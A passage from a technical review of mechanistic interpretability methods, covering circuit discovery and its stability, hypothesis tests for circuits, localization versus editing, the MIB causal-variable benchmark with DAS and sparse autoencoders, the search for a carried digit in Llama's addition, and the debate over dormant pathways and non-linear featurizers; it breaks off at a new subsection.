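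Another test is less convincing than it looks because it seems to have added more edges than the researchers describe. They report adding to the strict core only edges that occur in a single band's circuits. In the 1.4B model, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on the edges' own band and by 0.733 on the others. But in all five models, the gain on the edges' own band equals the entire accuracy gap between the core and the full circuit. This suggests that the test added every edge outside the strict core, including edges that several bands share, which would help those bands too.

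The authors also copied internal states between runs with words from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied state at least 94% of the time, whichever bands the words came from. Copying worked best in late layers, where the state may already contain the answer. The result therefore shows that the bands represent answers in the same way, but is weaker evidence of how the model computes them.

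In a smaller replication on subject-verb agreement, circuits again transferred well between bands, and the edges shared by at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all the accuracy. Circuits for rare words were not consistently larger, so that difference in size may be specific to copying.

### A control with two mechanisms

High transfer is informative only if the method can detect a real difference. This was tested using a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt indicated whether the model should copy the word that had followed an earlier one or ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a memorized table. Seven of ten small transformers learned both rules. In six of these seven, disabling the attention heads after the first layer impaired copying but not the memorized rule, and disabling the MLP blocks in the same layers did the reverse. The two rules therefore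 depended on different components in those six models.

The researchers then applied the same circuit analysis to these six models.

| Comparison | Average overlap | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits for the same rule, from different samples | 79% | over 99% |
| Circuits for different rules, tested on the other rule | 21% | 58% |

The analysis detected the difference between the two rules in all six models, which makes the word-frequency result more credible, although these rules differ far more than two slightly different ways of copying would. The frequency study could not reliably detect accuracy advantages smaller than about 1 to 3 percentage points. ACDC also made one decision about each edge for all word positions, so the study could not show whether two bands use the same edge at different positions.

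They considered using a reversed version of the copying task as a control, but the model they tested had 0% accuracy on it. Since the model had not learned the behavior, they did not look for a circuit.

### Selected edges and whole components

How similar two circuits look also depends on what the researcher keeps when testing them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* distinguishes two procedures:

- Edge-level evaluation keeps only the selected edges and replaces the signal on every other edge.
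- Source-level evaluation keeps all outgoing edges of any component that has at least one selected edge.

Source-level evaluation can add a large part of the model to the circuit. For example, if a method selects one of the 409 outgoing edges of a head in GPT-2 Small's first layer, source-level evaluation keeps the other 408. In the Pythia study, this raised the strict core's accuracy by 22 percentage points in the 70M model and by 85 points in the 1.4B model, from about 12% to 97%. A researcher who saw only the 97% figure would conclude that the strict core is nearly sufficient, when most of the accuracy comes from edges that ACDC left out.

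Source-level evaluation suits claims about which components matter, because it tests those components with their connections intact. For claims about particular edges, it gives only an upper bound. Many earlier studies compared circuits as sets of heads or other components, so their evidence that two tasks share heads doesn't show that the heads are connected in the same way in both tasks.

### Stability across samples and settings

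Some differences between circuits come from sampling. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) distinguishes non-identifiability from instability. Non-identifiability means that several circuits would remain equally good even with unlimited data, so the evidence cannot identify a unique one. A method is unstable if it returns a different circuit because the sample changed, in which case more data or better estimates might help. Instability is consistent with non-identifiability but doesn't prove it.

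Resampling each dataset 100 times with replacement and running EAP-IG on each sample produced different circuits. Across three tasks and three models, their average overlap was 56%, measured as the edges two circuits share divided by all the edges in either one. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share about 72% of their edges. Paraphrasing the prompts or generating new ones from the same templates gave an overlap of about 80%.

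Part of the instability comes from the model. Even with exact patching, an edge's effect varied between prompts by about half its average size. With EAP, which approximates patching, the variation was often larger than the average. A ranking from a small sample of prompts can therefore change a lot near the cutoff, even if the most important edges stay the same.

The circuit found also depends on the method and its settings. For a year-comparison task in an instruction-tuned Llama model with about 1 billion parameters, several variants of EAP produced circuits that disagreed with the model on 20% of prompts, but their overlap with a reference circuit ranged from 9% to 57%. The same comparison on IOI is less informative. Those circuits had only 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, and differences among circuits that all fail a test don't show that there is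 more than one correct circuit.

The same caution applies to *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026), which asked whether two competent auditors would reach compatible conclusions about GPT-2 Small on IOI. Mahale combined published options for seven choices, including the method, replacement values and circuit size rule. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the median overlap between two circuits was 4%. About 48% of the circuits pointed mainly to early layers and 44% to late layers. But a third of the circuits had only 10 edges, and the smallest circuits chose the right name about half the time, no better than guessing. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs still disagreed about which layers mattered most, compared with 38% for random circuits.

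Mahale also presents evidence against the idea that different circuits compute the same thing. Cohen's kappa measures how often two circuits succeed and fail on the same prompts, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect. The average kappa was 0.015, and it stayed below 0.05 even for the largest circuits, which were about 95% accurate. The circuits got about the same number of prompts right, but their errors overlapped little more than chance would predict.

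In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, by contrast, pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of prompts in the four larger models. These figures do not correct for chance. Average accuracy ranged from 88% to 96% among these models. Two circuits that make errors independently would agree on 79% of prompts if each were 88% accurate, and on 92% if each were 96% accurate, so the reported agreement is about what independent errors would produce. The study gives good evidence that the circuits do equally well across word frequencies, but not that they make the same mistakes.

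### Sufficiency, necessity and minimality

Passing one test may not be enough to support a circuit claim. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) introduces three strict tests for properties an ideal circuit should have.

- The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the full model are equally likely to outscore each other on a prompt. With the tolerance they chose, the circuit should do better on 40% to 60% of prompts.
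- The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the rest of the model's scores are still related to the full model's. If they are, the rest still contains information about the task.
- The minimality test checks each edge for redundancy. The researchers add a random path to the circuit, remove one of its new edges and record how much the score changes. After many repetitions, they know how little an irrelevant edge matters, and they look for circuit edges that matter no more than that.

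They applied these tests to six published circuits.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits compiled from programs | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring (naming a function's next argument) | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than (completing a date range) | fail | fail | fail |

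About 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit and half of those in the greater-than circuit could be removed without much loss of faithfulness. A circuit without the Negative Name Mover Heads could fail the equivalence test by outscoring the model on most prompts, so failing this test is weaker evidence against a circuit than it may seem. Redundancy also makes the independence test hard to pass, because a circuit that the model uses will fail if the model can do the task by a second route.

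Shi and colleagues also ran an easier test, comparing the circuits with random ones. The IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. Removing any of the four circuits from trained models did more damage than removing random sets of the same size from the rest of the model. These circuits are therefore much better than chance, although none of the four passes all three strict tests.

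The damage test is also flawed, because more damage doesn't always mean that a researcher has removed more of the mechanism. With counterfactual replacement values, replacing only the edges in the IOI or greater-than circuit changed the model's behavior more than replacing every edge did. Replacing only the circuit mixes signals from two prompts, which replacing every edge does not.

### Worst-case prompts

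Averages can also hide prompts on which a circuit fails completely. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for the pairs of original and replacement prompts on which a published circuit's output differs most from its model's, and found that the IOI circuit can fail systematically on ordinary sentences.

The docstring examples suggest how such failures happen. In one, the model gave the highest score to the correct next argument, "node", but the circuit gave it to "file", which appeared only in the replacement prompt. In another, the model correctly chose "names" and the circuit chose "image", again from the replacement prompt. In both cases, the circuit could not outweigh the misleading signal from the rest of the model. The worst pair for greater-than was milder. After a sentence about a dispute that began in 1694, both the model and the circuit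 ranked 95 first, so the circuit still followed the rule.

A worst-case search selects for failures, so it can't show how common they are. It does show where a claim about a whole task needs a limit. Two circuits with the same average faithfulness may fail on quite different prompts.

### Unique circuits, equivalent sets and stable cores

One argument for seeking a unique circuit is that the model performs only one computation on each prompt, so if two circuits explain the answer through different edges, at most one can be a complete explanation. Méloux and colleagues suggest moving toward uniqueness with stricter criteria from causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a more complex system. An explanation would have to account for all of the model's states and justify each omission by its causal effect. The compiled circuits show that strict standards can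 be met in principle, but in a large model with many partly redundant routes, the circuit that meets them might include most of the model.

Other researchers accept any circuit from a set of equivalent ones. Méloux and colleagues compare this with classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe a system in different terms but make the same predictions. If two circuits make the same predictions on every test relevant to a researcher's purpose, insisting on one adds nothing. But the equivalence holds only for the tests performed. Circuits with the same accuracy may fail on different prompts, so a researcher who wants to explain the model's errors can't treat them as interchangeable.

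Researchers can avoid choosing between whole circuits by looking for a stable core of edges that recur across them. *CIRCUS* (2026) repeats the search under many settings and sorts edges into core, contingent and noise by how often they appear. An edge that appears under every reasonable setting is less likely to be the product of any one of them. *Certified Circuits* (2026) seeks guarantees that a circuit will not change when researchers slightly alter the examples. But the size of the core depends on which settings researchers include and how often an edge must recur. In the largest Pythia model, the core kept only 14% of the circuit's accuracy when edges had to appear in all five conditions, but nearly all of it when they had to appear in three.

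Stable parts may also be too general to explain a particular task. Li and Subramani found that circuits made of whole components were consistent across prompts for the same task, but overlapped heavily with circuits for other tasks. Removing these circuits damaged performance on other tasks as much as on their own. Removing circuits made of individual neurons mainly damaged their own task, but few of the neurons recurred across that task's prompts. Testing a core therefore requires checking its effect on other tasks as well as repeating the search.

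### Localization and editing

Some researchers judge a location by whether it helps them change the model. This standard is more practical than the others because they can check whether an edit works without settling on a unique circuit. For example, if a method locates a fact in a certain layer, editing that layer should change the fact.

Hase and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, challenged this reasoning. They compared where causal tracing, a form of activation patching, locates a fact with how well edits to different layers change it. The tracing results didn't help predict which layer was best to edit, and edits could succeed far from the location that tracing identified. A successful edit at the predicted location is therefore weak evidence by itself, because it doesn't show that stronger localization leads to better edits, that the edit had to be there, or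 that another location would not have worked better.

The localization can still be correct despite this result. Patching finds where the model carries information that affects its current answer, while an edit changes that answer by adding something. A researcher can make such an edit at many points in the computation, including points after the model has retrieved the fact.

In reply, *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues that the connection depends on the localization method. It distinguishes components that retrieve a fact from later ones that turn it into an answer in the required format. Methods that trace effects on the output tend to select the later components. Editing these may suppress an answer in one format, but the model may still produce it in another or recover it after a little retraining. Editing the components that retrieve the fact was more robust. Testing a localization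 by changing the format or retraining the model is therefore more informative than checking whether the edit works on the original question.

### Reporting a circuit

In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose evaluating mechanistic claims on five dimensions instead of one. The tests a researcher needs depend on what the circuit is supposed to show.

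| Claim | Evidence to report |
|---|---|
| These edges can do the task | Accuracy and faithfulness on new prompts with only the selected edges intact |
| The search finds these edges reliably | Overlap across repeated samples and reasonable settings |
| Two conditions use different mechanisms | Scores of each circuit on both conditions, and the same scores for repeated searches within one condition |
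| The model relies on this circuit | Damage from removing it, compared with random sets of the same size and with damage to other tasks |
| This is a good place to edit | Results of edits here and elsewhere, including on reworded questions |

To measure overlap between circuits, Méloux and colleagues suggest at least 100 resamples and tentatively propose 80% as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. ACDC is too slow for that many resamples, since the 75 circuits in the Pythia study took about 736 GPU-hours, or nearly 10 hours each. The Pythia study recommends at least three searches, or five for models with a billion parameters or more, and keeping the edges that appear in most of them.

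A transfer test also requires a circuit that is faithful on the data used to find it. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), an EAP circuit found on IOI sentences with one name order had a faithfulness of −0.12 on that order and 0.20 on the other. Both scores are too low to show whether the two orders share a mechanism.

The model must also be able to do the task in both conditions. In the main comparison, Pythia-70M answered 30% of the copying prompts correctly for the rarest words and 67% for the most common. A circuit in this model may score worse on rare words just because the model has difficulty with them, so researchers should report the full model's accuracy next to the circuit's for each condition.

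## Locating a single variable inside a model

A circuit does not specify what its parts represent during the computation. MIB's second track, causal variable localization, starts from a hypothesis about the model's algorithm and its intermediate quantities, called causal variables. A method has to find where the model represents one of these variables.

### Swapping the carried digit

Mueller and colleagues hypothesize that a model does addition by the written method taught in schools. This method adds the ones digits, carries a 1 if the sum is above 9, and adds the carried digit to the tens digits. The variable to locate is the carried digit, which is 1 for 17 + 25 and 0 for 30 + 47.

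An interchange intervention gives a variable the value it would have on another input. The researcher makes the same swap in the algorithm and in the model:

1. Work through 17 + 25 with the algorithm, but set the carried digit to 0, its value for 30 + 47. The ones digit is still 2 and the tens digit is now 1 + 2 + 0 = 3, so the answer changes from 42 to 32.
2. Run the model on 30 + 47 and save the part of its activations that supposedly holds the carried digit.
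3. Run the model on 17 + 25, overwrite that part with the saved values, and read the answer.

If the model answers 32, the swap had the effect the algorithm predicts. If it still answers 42, the swapped part doesn't control the carried digit. If it answers 77, the swap transferred the whole answer to the other problem.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of input pairs for which the model's answer after the swap matches the algorithm's. It tests the hypothesis and the location together, so a low score can mean that either is wrong.

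IIA can distinguish between algorithms that are equally accurate. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) asked Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, whether a price lies between two bounds. They used only questions whose bounds were between $2.50 and $7.50 apart, because Alpaca made too many errors on the others and they needed a behavior to explain. They then compared four algorithms that all answer every question correctly. The two that check the price against one or both bounds separately reached an IIA at or above Alpaca's accuracy of 85%. The other two, which use the midpoint of the range or treat the range as a single unit, peaked at about 72%. Features chosen at random already scored about 60% for these two, so 72% is weaker evidence than it seems.

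### Separating a variable from the rest of a vector

A hidden vector usually holds many kinds of information, and a variable may not correspond to any single entry. Methods in this track therefore use a featurizer, a reversible function that re-expresses the vector in new coordinates, called features. The researcher swaps some of the features and converts the result back.

Suppose a vector has two entries and the variable lies along the direction (0.6, 0.8). The original activation is (5, 0), whose value along that direction is 0.6 × 5 = 3. The counterfactual activation is (0, 10), whose value is 0.8 × 10 = 8. The swap adds the difference of 5 along the direction, which gives (5, 0) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (8, 4). This vector has the counterfactual's value of 8 along the direction and keeps the original's value along the perpendicular direction.

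Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such directions. It starts with random perpendicular directions, makes swaps on training pairs, and adjusts the directions by gradient descent to bring the model's answers closer to the algorithm's predictions. The researcher chooses how many directions to use. Mueller and colleagues used 16 for the carried digit and half the size of the residual stream for the answer letter in multiple-choice questions. Boundless DAS, which Wu and colleagues introduced in their Alpaca study, also learns how many to use.

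The other baselines start from existing features:

- Neurons are the entries of the vector as they stand.
- Principal components are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them.
- Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features come from a separate network trained to rebuild each activation from a few features out of a very large set.
- The full-vector baseline swaps the entire vector, so it doesn't try to separate the variable from anything else.

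Mueller and colleagues train a mask to select which neurons, principal components or SAE features to swap. The training uses the algorithm's predictions but does not change the features.

### Results on MIB

On every task except IOI, Mueller and colleagues tried each method on the residual stream at every layer and a few token positions. The table gives IIA for Llama-3.1 8B in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in parentheses.

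| Features | MCQA: answer letter | MCQA: position of right option | RAVEL: continent | Addition: carried digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94 (100) | 77 (91) | 75 (83) | 54 (65) |
| Neurons | 86 (100) | 66 (73) | 68 (80) | 47 (58) |
| Principal components | 65 (99) | 53 (74) | 62 (74) | 37 (56) |
| SAE features | 80 (99) | 58 (65) | 64 (72) | 38 (55) |
| Full vector | 77 (100) | 46 (68) | 53 (62) | 35 (45) |

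Across all models and variables scored by IIA, DAS has the highest average in 17 of 18 comparisons. The exception is the carried digit in Gemma, where every method averages between 29% and 33%.

A best-layer score of 100% for the answer letter doesn't require any understanding of the mechanism. The vector at the last token of the last layer determines the model's output, so copying the whole vector must transfer the answer. The average over layers is more informative, because a method can only score well on it if it isolates the letter before the model is ready to output it.

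The position of the right option is a stricter test. Mueller and colleagues average over counterfactuals that move the right option, change the letters, or do both. An intervention that does nothing scores about 33%, because it passes only when just the letters change and the answer should stay the same. One that copies the counterfactual's answer also scores about 33%, because it passes only when the option moves and the letters stay the same. DAS scored 84% to 100% in its best layer for every model on both MCQA and ARC Easy. This is good evidence for the hypothesis that the models first work out where the right option is and then look up its letter, although the MCQA test sets are small.

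RAVEL tests whether a method can isolate one attribute of a city. Half of the counterfactuals are questions about another attribute, and half are Wikipedia sentences that mention the city. DAS averages between 57% and 75% on the three attributes. Llama answers 66.5% of RAVEL questions correctly and Gemma 70.5%, both below the 75% threshold in the circuit track. Mueller and colleagues consider this accuracy good, given the number of possible countries and languages, and they leave out the questions that the models get wrong.

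IOI is scored differently. The hypothesis is that GPT-2 Small's S-Inhibition Heads carry two signals, one for the repeated name's position and one for the name itself. Mueller and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts the logit difference as 0.048 + 2.005 × position + 0.768 × name, where each signal is 1 normally and −1 when a swap reverses it. They measured the mean squared error between this prediction and the model's logit difference after a swap. DAS has the lowest error for both signals (2.20 for position and 2.08 for the name), compared with 2.45 and 2.82 for swapping whole heads. An error of 2.08 means the prediction is typically off by 1.4 logits, which is almost as large as the 1.5-logit change the formula predicts from reversing the name signal. Some of that error is probably ordinary variation between sentences, but the evidence for a separate name signal is weaker than the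 evidence for the position signal.

### DAS and sparse autoencoders

DAS learns its features from the algorithm's predictions, separately for each variable, whereas an SAE learns its own in advance, without information about the hypothesis. Mueller and colleagues therefore find DAS's lead unsurprising and treat its scores as a reference level for unsupervised methods.

The comparison between SAE features and neurons is fairer, because the same mask training selects from both. SAE features have a lower average than neurons in all 16 comparisons. In their best layers, they score higher in three of the 16, each time by one point. Training an SAE therefore brought no benefit for locating a variable that the researcher already had in mind.

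SAEs are at a disadvantage in this test because they can't rebuild an activation exactly. Mueller and colleagues leave the unexplained remainder at its original value during a swap, so any information it contains about the variable isn't swapped. The mask also chooses from far more SAE features than neurons, which makes overfitting more likely on MCQA, where it trained on only about 300 pairs. But SAE features also did worse on ARC Easy, which had about 9,000 pairs. MIB doesn't test the main reason to use an SAE, which is to suggest variables that nobody has hypothesized. DAS can't do this because it needs a hypothesis before it can train.

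### Featurizers from the 2025 shared task

Both methods submitted to this track in the 2025 competition extend DAS. According to Arad and colleagues, the non-linear featurizer adds a small neural network that mixes the features during training. The "orthogonal" featurizer only passes the features through tanh, a function that compresses large values. The table gives IIA for Llama, in the same format as before.

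| Variable | DAS | Orthogonal | Non-linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL: continent | 75 (83) | 84 (89) | 83 (89) |
| RAVEL: country | 58 (64) | 70 (79) | 70 (78) |
| RAVEL: language | 63 (70) | 72 (79) | 72 (79) |
| MCQA: position of right option | 77 (91) | no score | 81 (94) |
| Addition: carried digit | 54 (65) | 53 (65) | no score |

The gains on RAVEL average 8 to 12 points, which is too large to be sampling error on a test set of 1,000 examples. The 4-point gain on MCQA could easily be chance because it was measured on only 50 questions. On RAVEL, the non-linear featurizer did no better than the orthogonal one despite being much more flexible, so the improvement probably doesn't depend on the extra flexibility. Arad and colleagues call for more controls because a flexible featurizer can learn to compute a variable itself.

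### Two kinds of pairs for the carried digit

The orthogonal featurizer made no progress on the carried digit, which is the clearest failure in the track. This failure also shows how the choice of counterfactuals can make a method appear to succeed.

Mueller and colleagues tested the carried digit with equal numbers of two kinds of pairs. In one kind, the counterfactual changes the carried digit but keeps the tens digits of both numbers. Their example pairs 17 + 75 = 92 with 11 + 71 = 82. (In one passage, they describe these pairs as leaving the carried digit unchanged, but the example and the appendix show that it changes.) Setting the carried digit to 0 in the original problem should turn 92 into 82. On such pairs, the carried digit seemed to be at the last token in Llama's middle layers, whether they used DAS or the full vector.

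However, 82 is also the counterfactual's own answer. A vector that holds the tens digit of the answer, or the whole answer, would pass this test without holding the carried digit. Random pairs separate these possibilities, as 17 + 25 and 30 + 47 show:

| What the swap transfers | Answer to 17 + 25 after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 42 |
| Carried digit | 32 |
| Tens digit of the answer | 72 |
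| Whole answer | 77 |

Mueller and colleagues report total failure on random pairs. They conclude that what looked like the carried digit was probably the tens digit of the answer, which always changes along with the carried digit in the other kind of pair.

The published score averages results on random pairs of problems and pairs that change only the carried digit. Two random problems have the same carried digit about half the time, so an intervention that does nothing scores about 50% on the random pairs and 0% on the others, or about 25% overall. DAS scores 65% at its best layer in Llama. It could reach this with 80% on the pairs that change only the carried digit and 50% on the random pairs, where doing nothing would score about the same. A researcher who saw only the 65% might take it for partial success.

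In *Parasite Features* (2026), Llama-3.1 8B answers more than 99% of the two-digit problems correctly, yet methods that rotate the vector, as DAS does, can't align it with the carried digit. Poor performance therefore doesn't explain the failure. A model can meet the performance condition and still show no sign of the algorithm a researcher expects.

The failure doesn't prove that the variable is absent either. Mueller and colleagues searched only two token positions, the last one and the end of the second number, and used 16 directions. They also suggest that Llama may represent the carried digit non-linearly. For example, two entries of a vector could be (1, 1) or (−1, −1) when there is a carried digit and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) when there isn't, so no single direction would separate the two cases. Swapping both entries would change the carried digit, but it would also transfer anything else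 that depends on them. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar null result for a learned set of carry directions and warns against concluding that the network lacks the information.

Related methods can find carried digits in a network that is known to need them. *PLOT* (2026) studies a small recurrent network trained to add 4-bit binary numbers exactly, and its best version locates the three carried digits with an IIA of 0.94. That network reads one pair of bits at a time, starting with the lowest, so it has to store the carried digit between steps. Llama reads each number as a single token and outputs the sum as a single token, so the format doesn't force it to work digit by digit.

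### Arithmetic by heuristics

Llama may instead add without a separate carried digit. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the mechanism that four models use to complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They focused on Llama3-8B, an earlier release of the model in MIB, and used only prompts that the model completes correctly. The circuit they found has a faithfulness of 0.96, and most of its computation happens in the MLP blocks of the middle and later layers.

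Within these blocks, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to produce the answers. Many respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when a number is even or in a certain range. Nikankin and colleagues call these types heuristics and wrote a program to sort the neurons into them. It classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation.

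Weak rules can combine to give an exact answer. For 17 + 25, suppose one group of neurons favors results from 40 to 49 and another favors results ending in 2. Then 42 is the only number both groups favor. The first group's response has to account for the carried 1, but the model doesn't need to store that digit separately.

Nikankin and colleagues tested the heuristics by disabling all the neurons for one heuristic at a time. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 points on prompts that fit the heuristic, and by less on prompts that didn't. They attribute the remaining accuracy partly to the other heuristics that apply to each prompt. Disabling neurons from several heuristics that fit a prompt lowered accuracy much more than disabling the same number from heuristics that didn't fit. Prompts that the model answered incorrectly had slightly weaker total support for the right number, not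 fewer matching neurons.

This account makes the missing carried digit less surprising, but an earlier component could still compute it and pass it to some of these neurons. The researchers also defined the types of heuristic themselves, and counted a neuron as a match if the prompts that activated it most strongly overlapped enough with the expected ones. They warn that models which split numbers into single digits, as Gemma does, may work differently.

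*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports more digit-by-digit structure, with separate groups of MLP neurons for the ones, tens and hundreds. Intervening on one group mainly changes the corresponding digit of the result. But the data used to find these neurons contains no problems that require carrying, so the separate groups are compatible with several ways of handling carries.

### Dormant pathways

When a swap does work, researchers disagree about how much it proves. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that swapping part of a vector can change the answer as predicted even if the model doesn't normally use that part. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden values:

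- h₁ = x, but the output ignores it.
- h₂ = 0 for every input, although the output would respond if it changed.
- h₃ = x, and this value determines the output.

The output is 2h₂ + h₃. For an input of 1, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. For an input of 5, they are (5, 0, 5) and the output is 5. The researcher takes the value along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ in the second run and swaps it into the first. This adds half of the difference of 4 in h₁ to both h₁ and h₂, which gives (3, 2, 1). The output is now 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the network had received a 5, although h₃ is still 1. The swap used the difference in h₁ to activate h₂, a pathway that is dormant on every real input.

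Makelov and colleagues expect this to happen often inside MLP blocks. In GPT-2 Small, an MLP block computes 3,072 values and compresses them into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the rest of the model. A learned direction can combine one of these disconnected dimensions, whose value differs between prompts, with a dormant one that affects the output.

They tested this on IOI by using DAS to find a single direction for the position of the repeated name. They searched in one MLP block that Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little, and in the residual stream after the same layer. If the logit difference falls by more than 100%, the model now prefers the wrong name on average.

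| What they swapped | Fall in logit difference | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| MLP block: learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP block: without the disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP block: all values | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream: learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: without the disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream: all values | 123.6% | 54.8% |

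In the MLP block, most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that is disconnected from the model's output, and swapping the whole block slightly helps the right answer. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers. They accept the residual-stream direction as faithful because it keeps most of its effect without the disconnected part and closely matches the direction to which the Name Mover Heads respond. They consider the residual stream safer in general because no earlier component's contribution to that position can bypass it.

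Makelov and colleagues also use dormant pathways to explain why edits can succeed in layers where a fact doesn't seem to be stored, as Hase and colleagues found. A common editing method makes a small change to the output weights of one MLP block. Makelov and colleagues show that this change has an effect close to that of intervening on a single direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the intervention almost never produced the new fact.

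### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend DAS, which several of them had developed. They reject the word "illusion" and see these directions as reflecting how networks distribute information. They argue that a faithful direction may also have a disconnected part, because real activations vary in ways that later layers ignore. A test that removes that part and checks whether the effect survives could therefore reject good explanations.

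Their example is h₃ in the network above, which both sides consider faithful. h₃ lies partly along the direction (0, −1, 2), which has no effect on the output because 2 × (−1) + 2 = 0. Once they remove this part, swapping from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so h₃ seems to fail the test.

This result depends on how the researcher scales the remaining vector, (0, 0.4, 0.2), which has length 0.45. Rescaling it to the usual length of 1 gives an output of 5, so h₃ passes, although Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the apparent failure worse. The misleading direction between h₁ and h₂ also passes, because this network's output depends on only one direction of the hidden values, and removing the disconnected part leaves that direction in both cases. Without rescaling, both fail, with outputs of 1.8 and 2.6. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test separates faithful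 directions from misleading ones. A real MLP block has hundreds of dimensions that affect the output, so the test can distinguish more there.

Their objections to the experiments are stronger. They read an IIA of about 4% in the MLP block as a failure to find anything, given that the model's accuracy is 91.6%. The fall in the logit difference can mislead because a large fall need not change any answers. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about half, but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that several components often share a signal, so one that consistently moves the logit difference halfway matters even if it can't change the answer alone.

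Wu and colleagues also criticize a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues changed GPT-2 XL's answer about a landmark's location. DAS learned a separate direction for each pair of facts, with no held-out facts to test it on. A direction trained this way only has to produce one particular answer, so its success is weak evidence of how the model recalls facts. This criticism doesn't apply to the IOI experiment, which tested on new names, objects and sentence templates.

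The two groups agree more than the word "illusion" suggests. Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI search and also got an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP block. They traced most of the signal to the attention heads of that layer, where Wang and colleagues had located two of the S-Inhibition Heads. A researcher who requires a high IIA on new examples would have rejected the MLP direction without any test for dormant pathways. But the 46.7% fall was an effect that the block doesn't have in normal runs, so a partial effect inside an MLP block is poor evidence that the model uses that block for the task. Comparing the partial effect with the effect of swapping the whole block takes little compute and helps check whether the model does use it.

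### Spurious pathways for the carried digit

*Parasite Features*, a later paper, finds the problem in MIB's own central case, the carried digit in two-digit addition, which had seemed a plausible variable for a model to use. The paper describes features that match a hypothesized algorithm through spurious pathways, and also finds them in a deliberately nonsensical task that links unrelated features of syntax. If a method eventually scores well on MIB's carried digit, researchers will therefore also have to show that Llama uses the located features in normal runs.

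It can be hard to tell whether an edit stays within the range of changes that real inputs produce. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) proposes a method for checking this. The researcher specifies the answers that a variable should control, such as the sums with and without the carried digit, and the method learns an edit from them. It then compares the size of that edit with the changes that ordinary interchange interventions make. If the edit is much larger, it may have switched on a pathway that no real addition problem uses.

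## What analysis finds in models that fail the task

A method that relies on a spurious pathway identifies a mechanism that the model does not use. Researchers can check how easily this happens by running the method on a model that cannot have the mechanism, such as a network with random weights. If the method identifies the mechanism there too, the same result on a capable model is weak evidence that the model uses it.

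In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter, Minder and colleagues ran this test on interchange interventions, the kind of swap MIB uses to locate causal variables, and some of their random networks got a perfect score.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

DAS looks for a variable by rotating a hidden vector before the swap. The general theory of causal abstraction does not limit researchers to rotations, so Sutter and colleagues asked what happens if the featurizer can be any reversible function. They prove that, for any network and any algorithm that solves the task, some featurizer then makes every swap come out as the algorithm predicts. The proof needs five assumptions:

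- The possible inputs form a list, even if the list is endless. This is true of text, because every text is a finite string of tokens.
- No two inputs produce the same hidden state in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some hidden state that makes the network give it.
- The network is large enough to give each variable in the algorithm a place of its own, in the right order, with at least one unused place in every layer.
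- The network solves the task.

Most of these assumptions are easy to meet. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random starting weights almost certainly satisfy the second assumption, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in theory for models with large vocabularies, but they cite evidence that it usually holds in practice.

To see how the proof works in the IOI task, suppose the algorithm's variable records whether the first or second name repeats. In the sentence about Mary and John, the second name repeats, so the answer is the first name, Mary. If the researcher swaps in the variable's value from a sentence where the first name repeats, the answer should change to John.

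Now suppose that the featurizer gives every sentence a number and writes it into two features. The Mary and John sentence becomes (7, 7) and the other sentence becomes (12, 12). Swapping the first feature gives (12, 7), which no real sentence produces, so the featurizer can map it to any unused hidden vector. The 7 identifies the names and the 12 identifies which name should repeat, which is enough information to map the pair to a vector that makes the network answer "John". The swap then has the predicted effect even if the network never computed which name repeats, because the featurizer computed it instead.

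Without a swap, the featurizer has to return the original vector, so the network gives its usual answer. The proof therefore assumes that the network solves the task. But Sutter and colleagues measured interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on runs with a swap, so a featurizer can get a perfect score even when the model fails on ordinary sentences.

### Perfect scores without the ability

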